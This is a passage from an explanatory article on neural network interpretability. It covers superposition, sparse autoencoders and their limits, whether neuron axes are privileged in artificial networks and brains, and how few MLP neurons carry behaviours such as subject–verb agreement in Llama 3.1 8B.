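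When a network had two neurons for five features, how many it represented depended on how often the features were active. When they were always active, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and ignored the rest. When each was zero 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was zero 90% of the time, it represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

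Without the ReLU, the network never represented more features than it had neurons. If two features point in opposite directions along one neuron, then when one is active at 1, the other has a projection of −1. The ReLU turns this into the correct answer, 0, but without it the −1 remains as an error. In a large layer, the overlaps between features can be much smaller, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

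A later study, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), trained similar networks on 1,000 features. The networks represented most features either almost fully or hardly at all, and tended to represent the more frequent ones better. The amount of superposition also depended on weight decay, a common training method that keeps weights small. Superposition therefore depends partly on how a network is trained, not only on the number of features in the world.

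In these experiments, the researchers chose the features, so they knew what to look for. Elhage and colleagues admit that it is very unclear how much of what they found carries over to real networks. Their evidence from real networks is indirect. For example, superposition should produce more polysemantic neurons where features are rarer, and InceptionV1 does have more of them in its later layers, which respond to more specific and therefore rarer things.

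Polysemantic neurons can also form without superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network with one neuron, either on or off, that must predict the next word in four equally common situations, each with a different correct word. If the neuron turns on in only one situation, the network predicts that word correctly but has to guess among three words in the others, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron turns on in two situations, the network always has to guess between two words, and its loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though the network does not store several features in separate directions. Finding polysemantic neurons in a real network is therefore weak evidence for superposition by itself.

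### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer does store features in superposition, we might be able to recover their directions from its activity. Bricken and colleagues tried this with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activity, **x**, in two steps:

**f** = ReLU(*W*ₑ(**x** − **b**₁) + **b**₂)

**x̂** = *W*₁**f** + **b**₁

The first step calculates how active each learned feature is. The second multiplies each feature's direction, a column of *W*₁, by the feature's activity and adds up the results. The vectors **b**₁ and **b**₂ are learned constants. Each direction has length 1, and there are usually many more directions than neurons. Training minimises:

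loss = average of (‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + *λ* × sum of the feature activities)

The first term measures how far the autoencoder's copy of the activity is from the original. The second penalizes using many features at once, so a larger *λ* means fewer active features but a less accurate copy. Neither term specifies what the features should mean.

Bricken and colleagues studied a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on eight billion samples of the layer's activity, and looked most closely at the one with 4,096 features. They analyzed features instead of neurons because so many neurons are polysemantic.

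One feature responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, but 81% of the tokens that activated this feature. The neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages. When the researchers removed the feature's contribution from the layer, the model became worse at predicting Arabic. The autoencoder learns only from the layer's activity, not from the model's predictions, so this is good evidence that the model uses the feature's direction.

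They also compared typical features with typical neurons:

| Test | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Median interpretability score from a person, out of 14 | 0 | 12 |
| Using a description to predict which tokens become more likely (chance 50%) | 58% | 74% |
| Median correlation with the closest match in a second model | 0.46 | 0.72 |

The scorer was one of the researchers, but did not know which items were neurons and which were features. The examples covered the full range of activity, because a polysemantic neuron can seem to have one meaning if we look only at what activates it most. The second model had the same design and training data but different random starting weights. The comparison leaves out 460 of the 4,096 features, which were never or almost never active, and this favours the features somewhat.

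Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, with up to 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text. For 82% of the features they checked, no neuron in the earlier layers correlated with the feature above 0.3. Automatically written descriptions also predicted the activity of features better than the activity of neurons.

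These studies are strong evidence that the features are easier to describe than neurons, but it is harder to establish whether the features are the units the network itself computes with.

### Objections to sparse autoencoders

Unlike a list of every neuron's activity, a list of active features doesn't describe a layer completely. When Bricken and colleagues replaced a layer's activity with a reconstruction from 4,096 features, the model's loss rose 21% as much as it did when they set the whole layer to zero. With 131,072 features, it rose 5.5% as much. These percentages may make the features seem more complete than they are, because the model does especially badly when the layer is set to zero.

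In Claude 3 Sonnet, the features left up to 35% of the variance in activity unexplained, and adding more features had diminishing returns. In Templeton and colleagues' largest autoencoder, about 65% of the features were inactive across a sample of ten million tokens, leaving about 12 million in use.

The features an autoencoder finds also depend on how many it has room for. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, in an autoencoder with 512 features. They found three in one with 4,096 features and many more in one with 16,384. One of the three responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text, so splitting a feature can reveal a real distinction. But a larger autoencoder had over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts, and it is hard to say which autoencoder's features are the network's units. Bricken and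 colleagues suggest that there may be no correct number of features.

Even autoencoders of the same size can learn different features. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activity from Llama 3 8B, starting from different random weights, and found that the autoencoders shared only about 30% of their features. One advantage of neurons is that they are the same for everyone who studies a given network.

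A related problem is absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. David Chanin and colleagues described a feature for words beginning with S that did not activate on "short", because a feature for "short" was active instead. The penalty in the loss encourages this. Suppose the activity for "short" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "begins with S" and one for the word itself. Using both features gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, before multiplying by *λ*. A single feature along the sum gives the same activity with a penalty of √2 ≈ 1.41. The autoencoder's loss is therefore lower if the general feature is inactive for this word, even if the network itself represents the first letter in the same way for every word.

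The most worrying objection is that the method seems to work on networks that have learned nothing. When Bricken and colleagues checked for this by shuffling their model's weights, the autoencoder found many features for single tokens, and they could not interpret most of the others. But in 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on language models with random weights, and the features got about the same automatic interpretability scores as those from trained models.

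This can happen because a random network still passes on information about its input. A feature that responds only to the word "the" is easy to describe but reveals little about what training changed. Saliency maps had failed similarly. A high interpretability score therefore cannot show that a feature is a unit of the trained network. Effects on the model's output, such as those of the Arabic feature, are better evidence. Neurons may do better than people assumed on this kind of evidence too, since Arora and colleagues found in 2026 that circuits made of neurons can be as small as those made of autoencoder features.

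### Population codes without a direction

Information spread over many neurons does not have to lie along a direction. In the earlier example, one neuron is active for A and the other for B, so their joint activity shows whether exactly one of A and B is present. But no weighted sum of the two neurons' activities with a single threshold can pick out those cases, so no direction represents this information.

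Elhage and colleagues describe a code that packs two numbers between 0 and 1, *x* and *y*, into one:

*t* = (⌊*Zx*⌋ + *y*) ÷ *Z*

Here *Z* is a whole number, and ⌊*Zx*⌋ means *Zx* rounded down. With *Z* = 10, the numbers *x* = 0.73 and *y* = 0.4 give *t* = (7 + 0.4) ÷ 10 = 0.74. The first decimal place of *t* gives *x* rounded down to the nearest tenth, and the remaining digits give *y*. But *x* = 0.13 and *y* = 0.9 give *t* = 0.19, so *t* can fall when *y* rises. We can recover *y*, but not by measuring how far the activity lies along a direction.

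Elhage and colleagues doubt that networks use such codes much. Each layer starts by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's activity, so a network would need extra neurons to unpack *y* before it could easily use it. They also think these codes would be hard to learn. These are sensible reasons to expect features to have directions, but they are not evidence that every feature does.

Some features may need more than one direction. The population vector for a monkey's reach needed two. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues found that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which also takes two dimensions. Bricken and colleagues suggest that autoencoders may keep splitting features partly because they use separate directions to cover a continuous shape.

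If no single neuron matters much in an experiment, the network could be using any of these codes. To choose between them, we need evidence about the directions themselves, or a theory of why networks would have them.

*A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory that connects the study of coding in brains with the search for features in artificial networks. The first of its three steps uses results about when a network must discover the hidden features behind its data. According to these results, a network trained to classify recovers the features "up to linear mixing", so each neuron's activity may be a weighted sum of several features. We should therefore expect features to correspond to directions, but we have no reason to expect one neuron for each.

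The second step is to undo the mixing. Klindt and colleagues use compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a long list of numbers from a shorter list of measurements when most of the numbers are zero. This theory gives conditions under which sparse coding can separate the features even when they outnumber the neurons. The third step is to use behavioural tasks to check whether the features match concepts that people understand.

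This argument for directions does not depend on the selectivity experiments. A language model roughly fits its first step, because predicting the next token means choosing one class from a fixed vocabulary. It is less clear how far the argument applies to brains, because a brain does many things besides classifying and has no fixed list of classes to learn.

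## Are the neuron axes special?

If the neuron axes of activation space are not special, a random direction should be as easy to interpret as a neuron, and we would learn little about how the network arranges its information from labeling a neuron a "lamp detector". Researchers have tested this by comparing neurons with other directions in artificial networks and in brains.

### Random directions and rotated axes

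An early comparison, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), found no difference between single units and random directions in activation space. From pictures that a network had not seen in training, Szegedy and colleagues picked out those that most activated a given unit, then did the same for random directions. In a network for handwritten digits, the top pictures for one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, the top photographs for random directions also seemed to belong together. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning is in the space as a whole and that neurons are no better than random directions for studying it.

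Four years later, Bau and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion with Network Dissection, which labels a unit by how well its active regions overlap with labelled parts of images. They randomly rotated the axes of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, so that each new axis was a mixture of all the units. The number of different concepts the layer matched fell by 80%, whereas it should have stayed about the same if every direction were equally meaningful. Smaller rotations had smaller effects.

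Rotating a layer's activity loses no information, because the next layer can undo the rotation. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), Zhou, Bau and colleagues confirmed this by retraining the top layers of AlexNet from scratch, with and without a random rotation of the activity they received. Accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it.

Both results can be true because Szegedy and colleagues looked at only a few top pictures per direction, while Network Dissection uses the most active 0.5% of positions in a large image set. Suppose one unit has an activity of 1 when a photograph shows a dog, and another has an activity of 1 when it shows a lamp. Among 100,000 photographs, 1,000 show dogs and 1,000 show lamps, and ten of these show both. The direction (0.71, 0.71) has a value of 1.41 for those ten and 0.71 for photographs with only a dog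 or only a lamp. Its top ten photographs all show both a dog and a lamp, so the direction seems to have a clear meaning.

But its top 500 photographs include 490 others, about half with dogs and half with lamps. If we count whole photographs, its overlap score for dogs is 255 ÷ (500 + 1,000 − 255) ≈ 0.20, compared with 0.50 for the dog unit's top 500. A random direction in a real layer mixes hundreds of units, so it would usually score much lower. Zhou and colleagues found a real example, a rotated direction whose top images consistently showed heads but whose overlap score over the whole image set was lower.

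The 2013 comparison was also informal, because Szegedy and colleagues judged the pictures by eye. With only ten digits, the top pictures for almost any direction will probably share some strokes. They acknowledged that top pictures don't explain what happens on other inputs. They were right that the information belongs to the whole space, but the rotation test is much better evidence about whether neurons are easier to label than other directions.

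How strongly a network favours its axes also depends on training. Zhou and colleagues found far fewer concepts in an AlexNet trained with batch normalization than in one trained without it, although the former was slightly more accurate (50.5% against 50.0%). They suspect that batch normalization makes it easy for a network to rotate its axes during training. This fits Morcos and colleagues' finding that batch normalization makes units less selective.

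### Why a network might favour its axes

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, begin with a network that has two layers of weights and no nonlinearity, so its output is *W*₂*W*₁*x*. If we rotate the first layer's activity with a matrix *O*, the second layer can reverse the rotation:

(*W*₂*O*⁻¹)(*OW*₁)*x* = *W*₂*W*₁*x*

The output is the same for every rotation, so a neuron in such a network could stand for anything.

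A ReLU changes this, because it acts on each neuron separately. It leaves the point (0, 1) unchanged. But if we first rotate the point by 45°, it becomes (−0.71, 0.71), and the ReLU sets the negative value to zero, leaving (0, 0.71). Rotating this back by 45° gives (0.5, 0.5) instead of (0, 1). Later layers can't in general recover the original point, because the ReLU maps other rotated points to (0, 0.71) too. For example, (0.2, 0.8) rotates to (−0.42, 0.71), which also becomes (0, 0.71).

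A privileged basis is a set of axes that a network's operations treat differently from other directions. These are usually the neuron axes, because most networks apply their nonlinearity to each neuron separately. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) presents this as one case of a more general effect, in which the choice of nonlinearity determines which directions are privileged.

Brown and colleagues took an image network that was 92% accurate on CIFAR-10, rotated one layer's activity before the nonlinearity, froze that layer and retrained the layers after it. Accuracy fell considerably, and it fell more when the rotated layer was later in the network. When they repeated this for one layer after another, the network performed about as badly as one whose early layers had random weights. Zhou and colleagues' network had recovered because they rotated the activity after the nonlinearity.

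Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, tested whether neuron axes affect learning. They trained 180 networks on CIFAR-10, rewarding some for matching the neurons of a reference network and others for differing from them. For every layer they tried, the matching networks were more accurate, and the gap was larger in deeper layers. This evidence is limited because their measure of matching also depends on the population as a whole, so the networks that had to differ may have lost useful information as well as useful axes.

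### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Even with a privileged basis, a network need not give each feature its own neuron. Suppose feature A gives two ReLU neurons activities of 0.8 and 0.6, and feature B gives them 0.6 and 0.8. Both neurons respond to both features, so they look polysemantic. But the next layer can read A with weights of 2.86 and −2.14. The weighted sum is about 1 when A is active, with or without B, and about 0 when only B is active.

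This layer has as many neurons as features, so there is no superposition. In the earlier example with five features in two neurons, no weighted sum of the neurons could isolate one feature from the other four. Polysemantic neurons show that features lie off the axes, but they don't show that there are more features than neurons.

However, the large weights in this arrangement amplify noise. If each neuron's activity has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the readout for A has noise of 0.36, compared with 0.1 if each feature had its own neuron. Perpendicular directions would avoid the problem, but ReLU activities are never negative, so the patterns for two features can be perpendicular only if they share no active neurons. Noise therefore favors using separate neurons, or separate groups of neurons, for different features in a ReLU network.

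Some neurons may look polysemantic because a calculation requires a mixture of variables. One way to multiply *x* and *y* is to calculate ((*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)²) ÷ 4. For 3 and 5, this gives (64 − 4) ÷ 4 = 15. A neuron that helps to calculate (*x* + *y*)² may respond when either number is large, so a researcher who thinks only about *x* and *y* would say it has two meanings.

The distinction affects which method to use. If features merely lie off the axes, we can in principle describe a layer completely with as many directions as it has neurons. If there are more features than neurons, we need a method that can find more directions than neurons, such as a sparse autoencoder.

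### Can people interpret learned directions more easily?

Network Dissection compared neurons with random directions, but researchers who study directions usually learn them from a layer's activity. Bricken and colleagues had only one person score both these learned directions and neurons. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024, revised March 2026) made a much larger comparison, with 481 online participants and two image networks, ResNet50 and VGG16.

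In each trial, participants saw nine images on the right that strongly activated a neuron or a learned direction, and nine on the left for contrast. They then chose which of two new images shared the pattern on the right, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Each participant saw only neurons or only learned directions.

The researchers tested 80 neurons from each network and learned a matching direction for each neuron. They took the 300 images that activated the neuron most and used non-negative matrix factorization to describe the whole layer's activity on these images as weighted sums of ten directions, with no negative weights. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten.

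| Experiment | Neurons | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, with similar subjects in both sets | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, with similar subjects in both sets | 77.1% | 81.5% |

In the first experiment, the images on the right might all show monkeys and those on the left other things, so participants could choose the new image with a monkey without noticing what pattern the unit responded to. For the second and third experiments, Colin and colleagues therefore chose contrasting images from the same or related categories, though they think this only partly solved the problem.

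If participants guessed whenever they could not see the pattern, the second experiment's scores imply that they saw it in about 52% of trials for neurons and 70% for learned directions. Directions were easier to interpret, but many neurons were interpretable too. Scores for directions were higher in deeper layers, while scores for neurons did not vary significantly with depth. Colin and colleagues also estimated how sensitive the networks' decisions were to each neuron and direction. Decisions were about equally sensitive to both in ResNet50 and slightly more sensitive to directions in VGG16.

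The comparison favours the directions in one respect, because the researchers chose each direction from ten candidates but had no such choice for neurons. Like the work of Szegedy and colleagues, it also relies on strongly activating images, so it doesn't test whether the same pattern explains weaker responses.

Colin and colleagues also measured how concentrated each direction was, on a scale from 0 (spread evenly over all the neurons) to 1 (a single neuron). The averages were 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16. In a layer of 256 neurons, a direction spread evenly over 100 of them would score 0.40, and one spread evenly over about 86 would score 0.45. ResNet50's lower average shows only that its directions are further from the neuron axes. Colin and colleagues interpret this as a sign of more superposition, but it can happen without superposition.

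The choice of unit also affected which network seemed easier to understand. The two networks did not differ significantly when compared by their neurons, but ResNet50 did better when they were compared by learned directions.

### Do brains and networks share axes?

We can also test whether the axes are arbitrary by comparing different brains or networks. If any rotation of the axes would work equally well, neurons in one should match neurons in another no better than random directions do. Standard comparisons can't detect a better-than-random match, because rotating the axes doesn't change their results. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, developed a measure that pairs up neurons with similar responses and can compare networks of different sizes.

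In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) applied tests of this kind to several types of brain data and to image and sound networks. They found consistent axes across individuals, across networks with different designs and training goals, and between brains and networks that process the same kind of input. They also report that these axes need fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages than other axes would, and improve generalisation under biologically realistic constraints.

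Brown and colleagues found that separately trained networks do not arrive at the same axes. They paired the neurons of two 20-layer image networks as well as possible, and the match did not improve when they made the networks up to 32 times wider. For most widths, two trained networks matched less well than two random ones. This is compatible with the result of Khosla and colleagues, who asked whether neurons match better than rotated axes do. Neurons can match better than rotated axes without being nearly the same in both networks. Chance events early in training probably also affect which axes a network ends up with, because later neurons matched much better when Brown and colleagues gave two networks the same frozen early layers.

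Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove in *Contravariance Theory* that under certain conditions networks must share axes. Suppose we can convert one network's activity into another's with weighted sums plus constants, both before a nonlinearity and at the next layer. A ReLU neuron switches from silent to active at some point, which puts a bend in the next layer's response. Weighted sums cannot remove or move a bend, so the two networks must have neurons that switch at the same points.

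The theorem also gives a minimum for how many neurons match. If a task needs at least 60 useful neurons in a layer of 100, at least 60% of the layer's neurons must have a counterpart in the other network. If the task needs only 10, the guaranteed minimum is 10%. The theorem therefore implies little about very wide networks like those Brown and colleagues studied. Real networks never match exactly, but Yamins and Nayebi prove approximate versions of the theorem for that case.

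Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021) tested single neurons more directly in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*. They used recordings of 159 neurons from a face-processing area in two macaques that had viewed 2,100 photographs of faces. They also trained a network, a β-VAE, to compress the faces into a few units and then reconstruct them, with a penalty that encourages the units to vary independently. Some units seemed to correspond to features such as age, gender or smiling. When 300 people chose a label for each of 11 units from 17 options, an average of 32% agreed on one, compared with about 12% expected by chance.

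Higgins and colleagues then predicted each neuron's responses from the network's units and measured how much the prediction relied on a single unit. The β-VAE scored higher than every other model they tried, and about as high as small groups of the monkeys' own neurons. When they replaced the neurons with random combinations of neurons, the score fell almost to a random baseline. This suggests that the network's units matched individual neurons rather than arbitrary directions in the neurons' activity.

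However, a rotation would have been a fairer test than those combinations. Every neuron had a positive weight in every combination, so the combinations overlapped heavily. Two such sets of weights typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.64, whereas after a rotation it would be 0. The researchers also kept only neurons that responded much more to faces than to other things, so the result may not extend to less selective cells.

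They could also use the activity of just 12 neurons, each matched to one β-VAE unit, to reconstruct faces that the network had not seen in training. The closest rival models needed 27 and 30 neurons, and their reconstructions were no better. But the β-VAE's few units did not capture everything that distinguishes one face from another. Only about 10% of the neurons had a single unit that explained more than half as much of their variation as all 50 units of the best rival model.

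### Which parts of a transformer have special axes?

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Attention layers use it to move information between tokens, and layers called MLPs process each token separately. Both add their results back to the stream. Inside an MLP, each neuron has its own nonlinearity, so the neuron axes form a privileged basis. The MLP's output is a weighted sum of its neurons' activations, so the output's axes are not privileged. This difference affects how small a circuit researchers can find.

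No obvious operation acts on each axis of the residual stream separately. The layers read from and write to the stream through weights, so in principle we could rotate it and adjust the weights to compensate. We could also rotate an attention head's value vectors, because the head averages them over tokens and then multiplies the result by more weights.

In practice, the stream's axes are not completely arbitrary. In 2022 Tim Dettmers and colleagues found features with unusually large values that lie along particular axes. One possible cause is Adam, a common training method. Adam adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so training depends on the choice of axes. But Nelson Elhage and colleagues showed in 2023 that transformers can also learn stream representations that do not depend on the axes.

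De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues tested how much the axes matter in 12 language models (*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, November 2026). They recorded the hidden states that pass from layer to layer as the models processed 627 sentences. For each unit in one model, they found the most similar axis in another and measured the correlation on sentences they had not used for matching. They then rotated the axes at random and repeated the procedure.

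The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The original axes did better in all 12 pairs of models, but the difference was small. A correlation of 0.27 accounts for about 7% of the variation in a unit's activity, and 0.25 for about 6%. Two copies of the same model with different starting weights matched better (0.30), but a rotation lowered their correlation by a similar amount.

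De Varda and colleagues also compared the models with brain scans of people reading the same sentences. In two experiments, randomly rotating the models' axes lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 and from 0.071 to 0.052, and the correlation fell for all 12 models in both. Each voxel in these scans is a small block of tissue containing many thousands of neurons, so the results can't show that single neurons in the brain match single units in a model. The models' original axes also matched linguistic properties, such as grammatical correctness and the emotional tone of words, better than rotated axes did.

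The researchers also searched for the rotation that best matched each target, and the original axes matched much less well. They call the axes "partially canonical". Their results also show why polysemantic neurons don't make the axes arbitrary: a neuron can respond to several things and still prefer some of them more clearly than a random direction would. The advantage may be larger for neurons inside MLPs, since hidden states are where we would least expect special axes.

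## How few neurons carry a behaviour in a language model?

Each neuron in a transformer's MLP layers has its own nonlinearity, so if single neurons are useful units anywhere in a language model, they should be useful there. But a large model has hundreds of thousands of these neurons, and labelling them explains little if every behaviour depends on most of them. Researchers have therefore tried to count the neurons a behaviour needs. Their answers range from a handful to nearly 300,000, mostly because they count different things.

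### Probes that may use only a few neurons

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Wes Gurnee and colleagues trained linear classifiers to detect properties of text from only *k* of a model's neurons. With *k* = 1, the classifier is a threshold on one neuron, like the one that worked for the sentiment neuron. The researchers tried over 100 properties in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

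"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" (Gurnee et al., 2023) reports single neurons in the middle layers that seemed dedicated to general properties of a text, such as its language. Early layers relied more on combinations of neurons. For example, several neurons might each respond to "social security" and to many unrelated phrases, while their sum was high mainly for "social security". Larger models tended to need fewer neurons per property, although this varied between properties.

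These probes only show that a few neurons carry the information. The model may not use them, or it may use hundreds of others as well.

### A circuit for subject–verb agreement

Arora and colleagues measured what a model uses. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B, which has 458,752 MLP neurons in 32 layers, and with a simple piece of grammar. After "The parents", the model should give "are" a higher score than "is". The difference between the two scores is the right verb's lead. To find the neurons behind it, the researchers:

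1. paired each sentence with one that needs the other form of the verb, such as "The parent";
2. estimated how much each neuron contributes to the lead, averaged over 300 pairs;
3. kept the neurons with the highest estimates and fixed all the others at their mean activity;
4. measured the lead on 40 new pairs.

The estimate in the second step is called an attribution score. It is the difference in the neuron's activity between the two sentences, multiplied by how much the lead would rise per unit of extra activity. If a neuron has an activity of 3 for "parents" and 1 for "parent", and each unit adds 0.2 to the lead, its score is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. Researchers can calculate these scores for all the neurons at once, whereas ablating them one at a time would take 458,752 runs per sentence.

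The neurons they keep form the circuit, which they judge by two numbers:

faithfulness = (lead with only the circuit − lead with no neurons) ÷ (normal lead − lead with no neurons)

completeness = (lead without the circuit − lead with no neurons) ÷ (normal lead − lead with no neurons)

Here "no neurons" means that every neuron is held at its mean. Suppose the normal lead is 5 and the lead with no neurons is 1. If the circuit alone gives a lead of 4.8, its faithfulness is (4.8 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.95. If the rest of the model gives a lead of 1.2 without the circuit, completeness is (1.2 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name. Measuring completeness helps detect redundancy, because if other neurons could do the same job, much of the lead would remain without the circuit.

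A circuit of about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both. The researchers counted a neuron twice if it mattered at two words in the sentence, so the circuit contains at most one in every 2,000 of the model's neurons. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller.

Earlier comparisons had favoured the features, partly because they used the MLP's outputs instead of its neurons. Each neuron multiplies a fixed list of weights by its activity, and the layer's output is the sum of the results. A neuron with an activity of 2 and weights of (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) adds (1, −1, 1, −1) to the output. Keeping this contribution takes one unit if we count neurons but four if we count output values. In Llama, the layer's output has 4,096 values. Circuits built from outputs were about 100 times as large as circuits built from neurons.

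The rest of the gap came from the scoring method. A common method, integrated gradients, averages a neuron's effect over several steps between the two sentences. With this method, circuits made of features were still somewhat smaller than circuits made of neurons. The difference disappeared when Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which treats the model's nonlinear parts as fixed while it calculates the effects. So the case for features over neurons rested partly on how researchers had made the comparison.

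However, the figure of 200 counts only MLP neurons, while attention keeps working normally. In "The secretaries near the cars", attention has to carry the fact that the subject is plural to the place where the model predicts the verb. The figure also omits the connections between neurons. When the researchers removed connections among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 to reach a faithfulness above 0.8. They accept that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

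### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also asked a version of Llama 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A model can answer this one by going from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. The method found 257 important neurons for the question. The researchers picked 23 that had meaningful automatically generated descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas, one for saying a capital and one for saying "Austin".

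They then multiplied each group's activity by a number between −4 and 4. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state. Changing any of the other groups also changed the top answer as expected, except for the group that represented the idea of a state. This is good evidence that the model takes the intermediate step. But the six groups contain only 23 neurons, 9% of those the method found, so they leave most of the circuit undescribed.

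One neuron, in layer 23, had a large effect by itself. Its description was "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". Varying its activity between zero and twice its normal value could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas", in most of the 50 questions. The neuron affects whether the model names a capital, but other neurons have to determine which one.

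### Groups that recur across millions of prompts

In both experiments, the researchers chose the behaviour first and then looked for its neurons. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) started with the neurons instead in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million pieces of text and looked for neurons that repeatedly mattered together.

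For each text, the researchers recorded the five neurons in each layer estimated to have the most influence on the model's top prediction for the next token. They then linked pairs of neurons that were recorded together at least eight standard deviations more often than expected by chance. For example, two neurons that are each recorded for 1% of texts should coincide by chance about 1,000 times in ten million texts, so they had to coincide at least about 1,250 times to be linked. A clustering program divided the linked neurons into groups, and the researchers kept groups of up to 128 neurons.

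They tested the groups on another ten million texts, or prompts. A group counted as explaining what some set of layers contributes to a prediction if it passed three tests:

- Setting the group's neurons to zero changes the prediction.
- Setting all the other neurons in those layers to zero leaves the prediction nearly the same.
- Setting the layers' neurons to zero, including the group, changes the prediction.

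The third test is necessary because any group of neurons would pass the second test in a layer that contributes nothing. The second and third tests left the model's 17 "always on" neurons alone. Each of these was among the most influential neurons for more than 20% of the texts.

They measured changes with KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. A change had to reach 0.7 to count, and "nearly the same" meant 0.2 or less. The second limit is fairly generous, since the divergence is only about 0.2 when the top token's probability falls from 90% to about 62% and the other tokens keep their relative proportions.

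The clearest group contains six neurons, one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14, that make the model predict a word starting with a vowel after "an". Removing them changed the model's top continuation of "Diagnostic services play an" from "essential" to "crucial". On 8,000 random prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons had little effect. When the researchers kept these six neurons and four that are always on, and removed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, the median divergence was only 0.053.

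Removing only the six neurons did more damage than removing nearly everything in their layers, which gave a median of 3.15. The other neurons in these layers may push the model towards words that start with a consonant but would otherwise fit well.

The group also seems specific to one task. It fully passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in "an". Other groups determine whether "is" or "are" follows "there", close brackets, or complete phrases such as "each other".

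Across all the prompts, though, the groups explain little. Only 10.3% of the new prompts had a group that accounted for the contribution of at least one layer, compared with 3% for a random baseline. For 3.3% of prompts, one group accounted for at least 12 layers. Even in these cases, the other layers and attention also contribute, so a group never explains a whole prediction by itself.

The groups also tend to do simple things. Shilov and colleagues had a language model classify many of them, and common phrases made up 31.3% of the prompts that the classified groups explained. Retrieving or computing something made up only 2.9%. However, the method finds frequent behaviours more easily, and it covers only the last token of each prompt. It would miss a group whose neurons work at several points in a sentence, so 10.3% is not an upper limit on what small groups can explain.

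### Losing one neuron out of six

To find out how the six "an" neurons work together, Shilov and colleagues tested every combination of them on 100 prompts. They set the other neurons in these layers to zero, except the always-on ones.

| Neurons kept, by layer | Mean KL divergence from the normal prediction |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| 14 and 5 | 0.07 |
| 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
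| 14 only | 0.68 |
| 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The layer 14 neuron restores most of the normal prediction by itself, and adding only the layer 5 neuron restores nearly all of it. Yet the group works just as well without the layer 14 neuron, so if researchers had ablated single neurons, as in the image-network experiments, they would have found nothing important.

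Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", and it can occur even when every neuron contributes. Suppose six neurons each add 2 to the log-odds of a vowel, which start at −4. With all six, the log-odds are 8 and the probability of a vowel is 99.97%. With five it is still 99.8%, with three it is 88%, and with none it is 2%. Removing one of the six barely changes the probability because it was already close to 100%.

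By contrast, one group depends heavily on a single neuron. Its seven neurons, in layers 23 to 27, help the model copy a name from earlier in a text. In one example, the text mentions a file called "Delta.exe", and without these neurons the model no longer repeats "Delta". In tests of this group, removing one neuron in layer 23 raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. So we can't tell from a group's size whether it can lose a member and still work.

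### Neurons for addition

In 2026, Sheridan Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of the same Llama model that help to add numbers. According to Shilov and colleagues, the model reuses this mechanism for questions about hours, weekdays and months, and still adds in base 10. To find the month six months after August, for example, it computes 8 + 6 = 14, which it must then convert to February.

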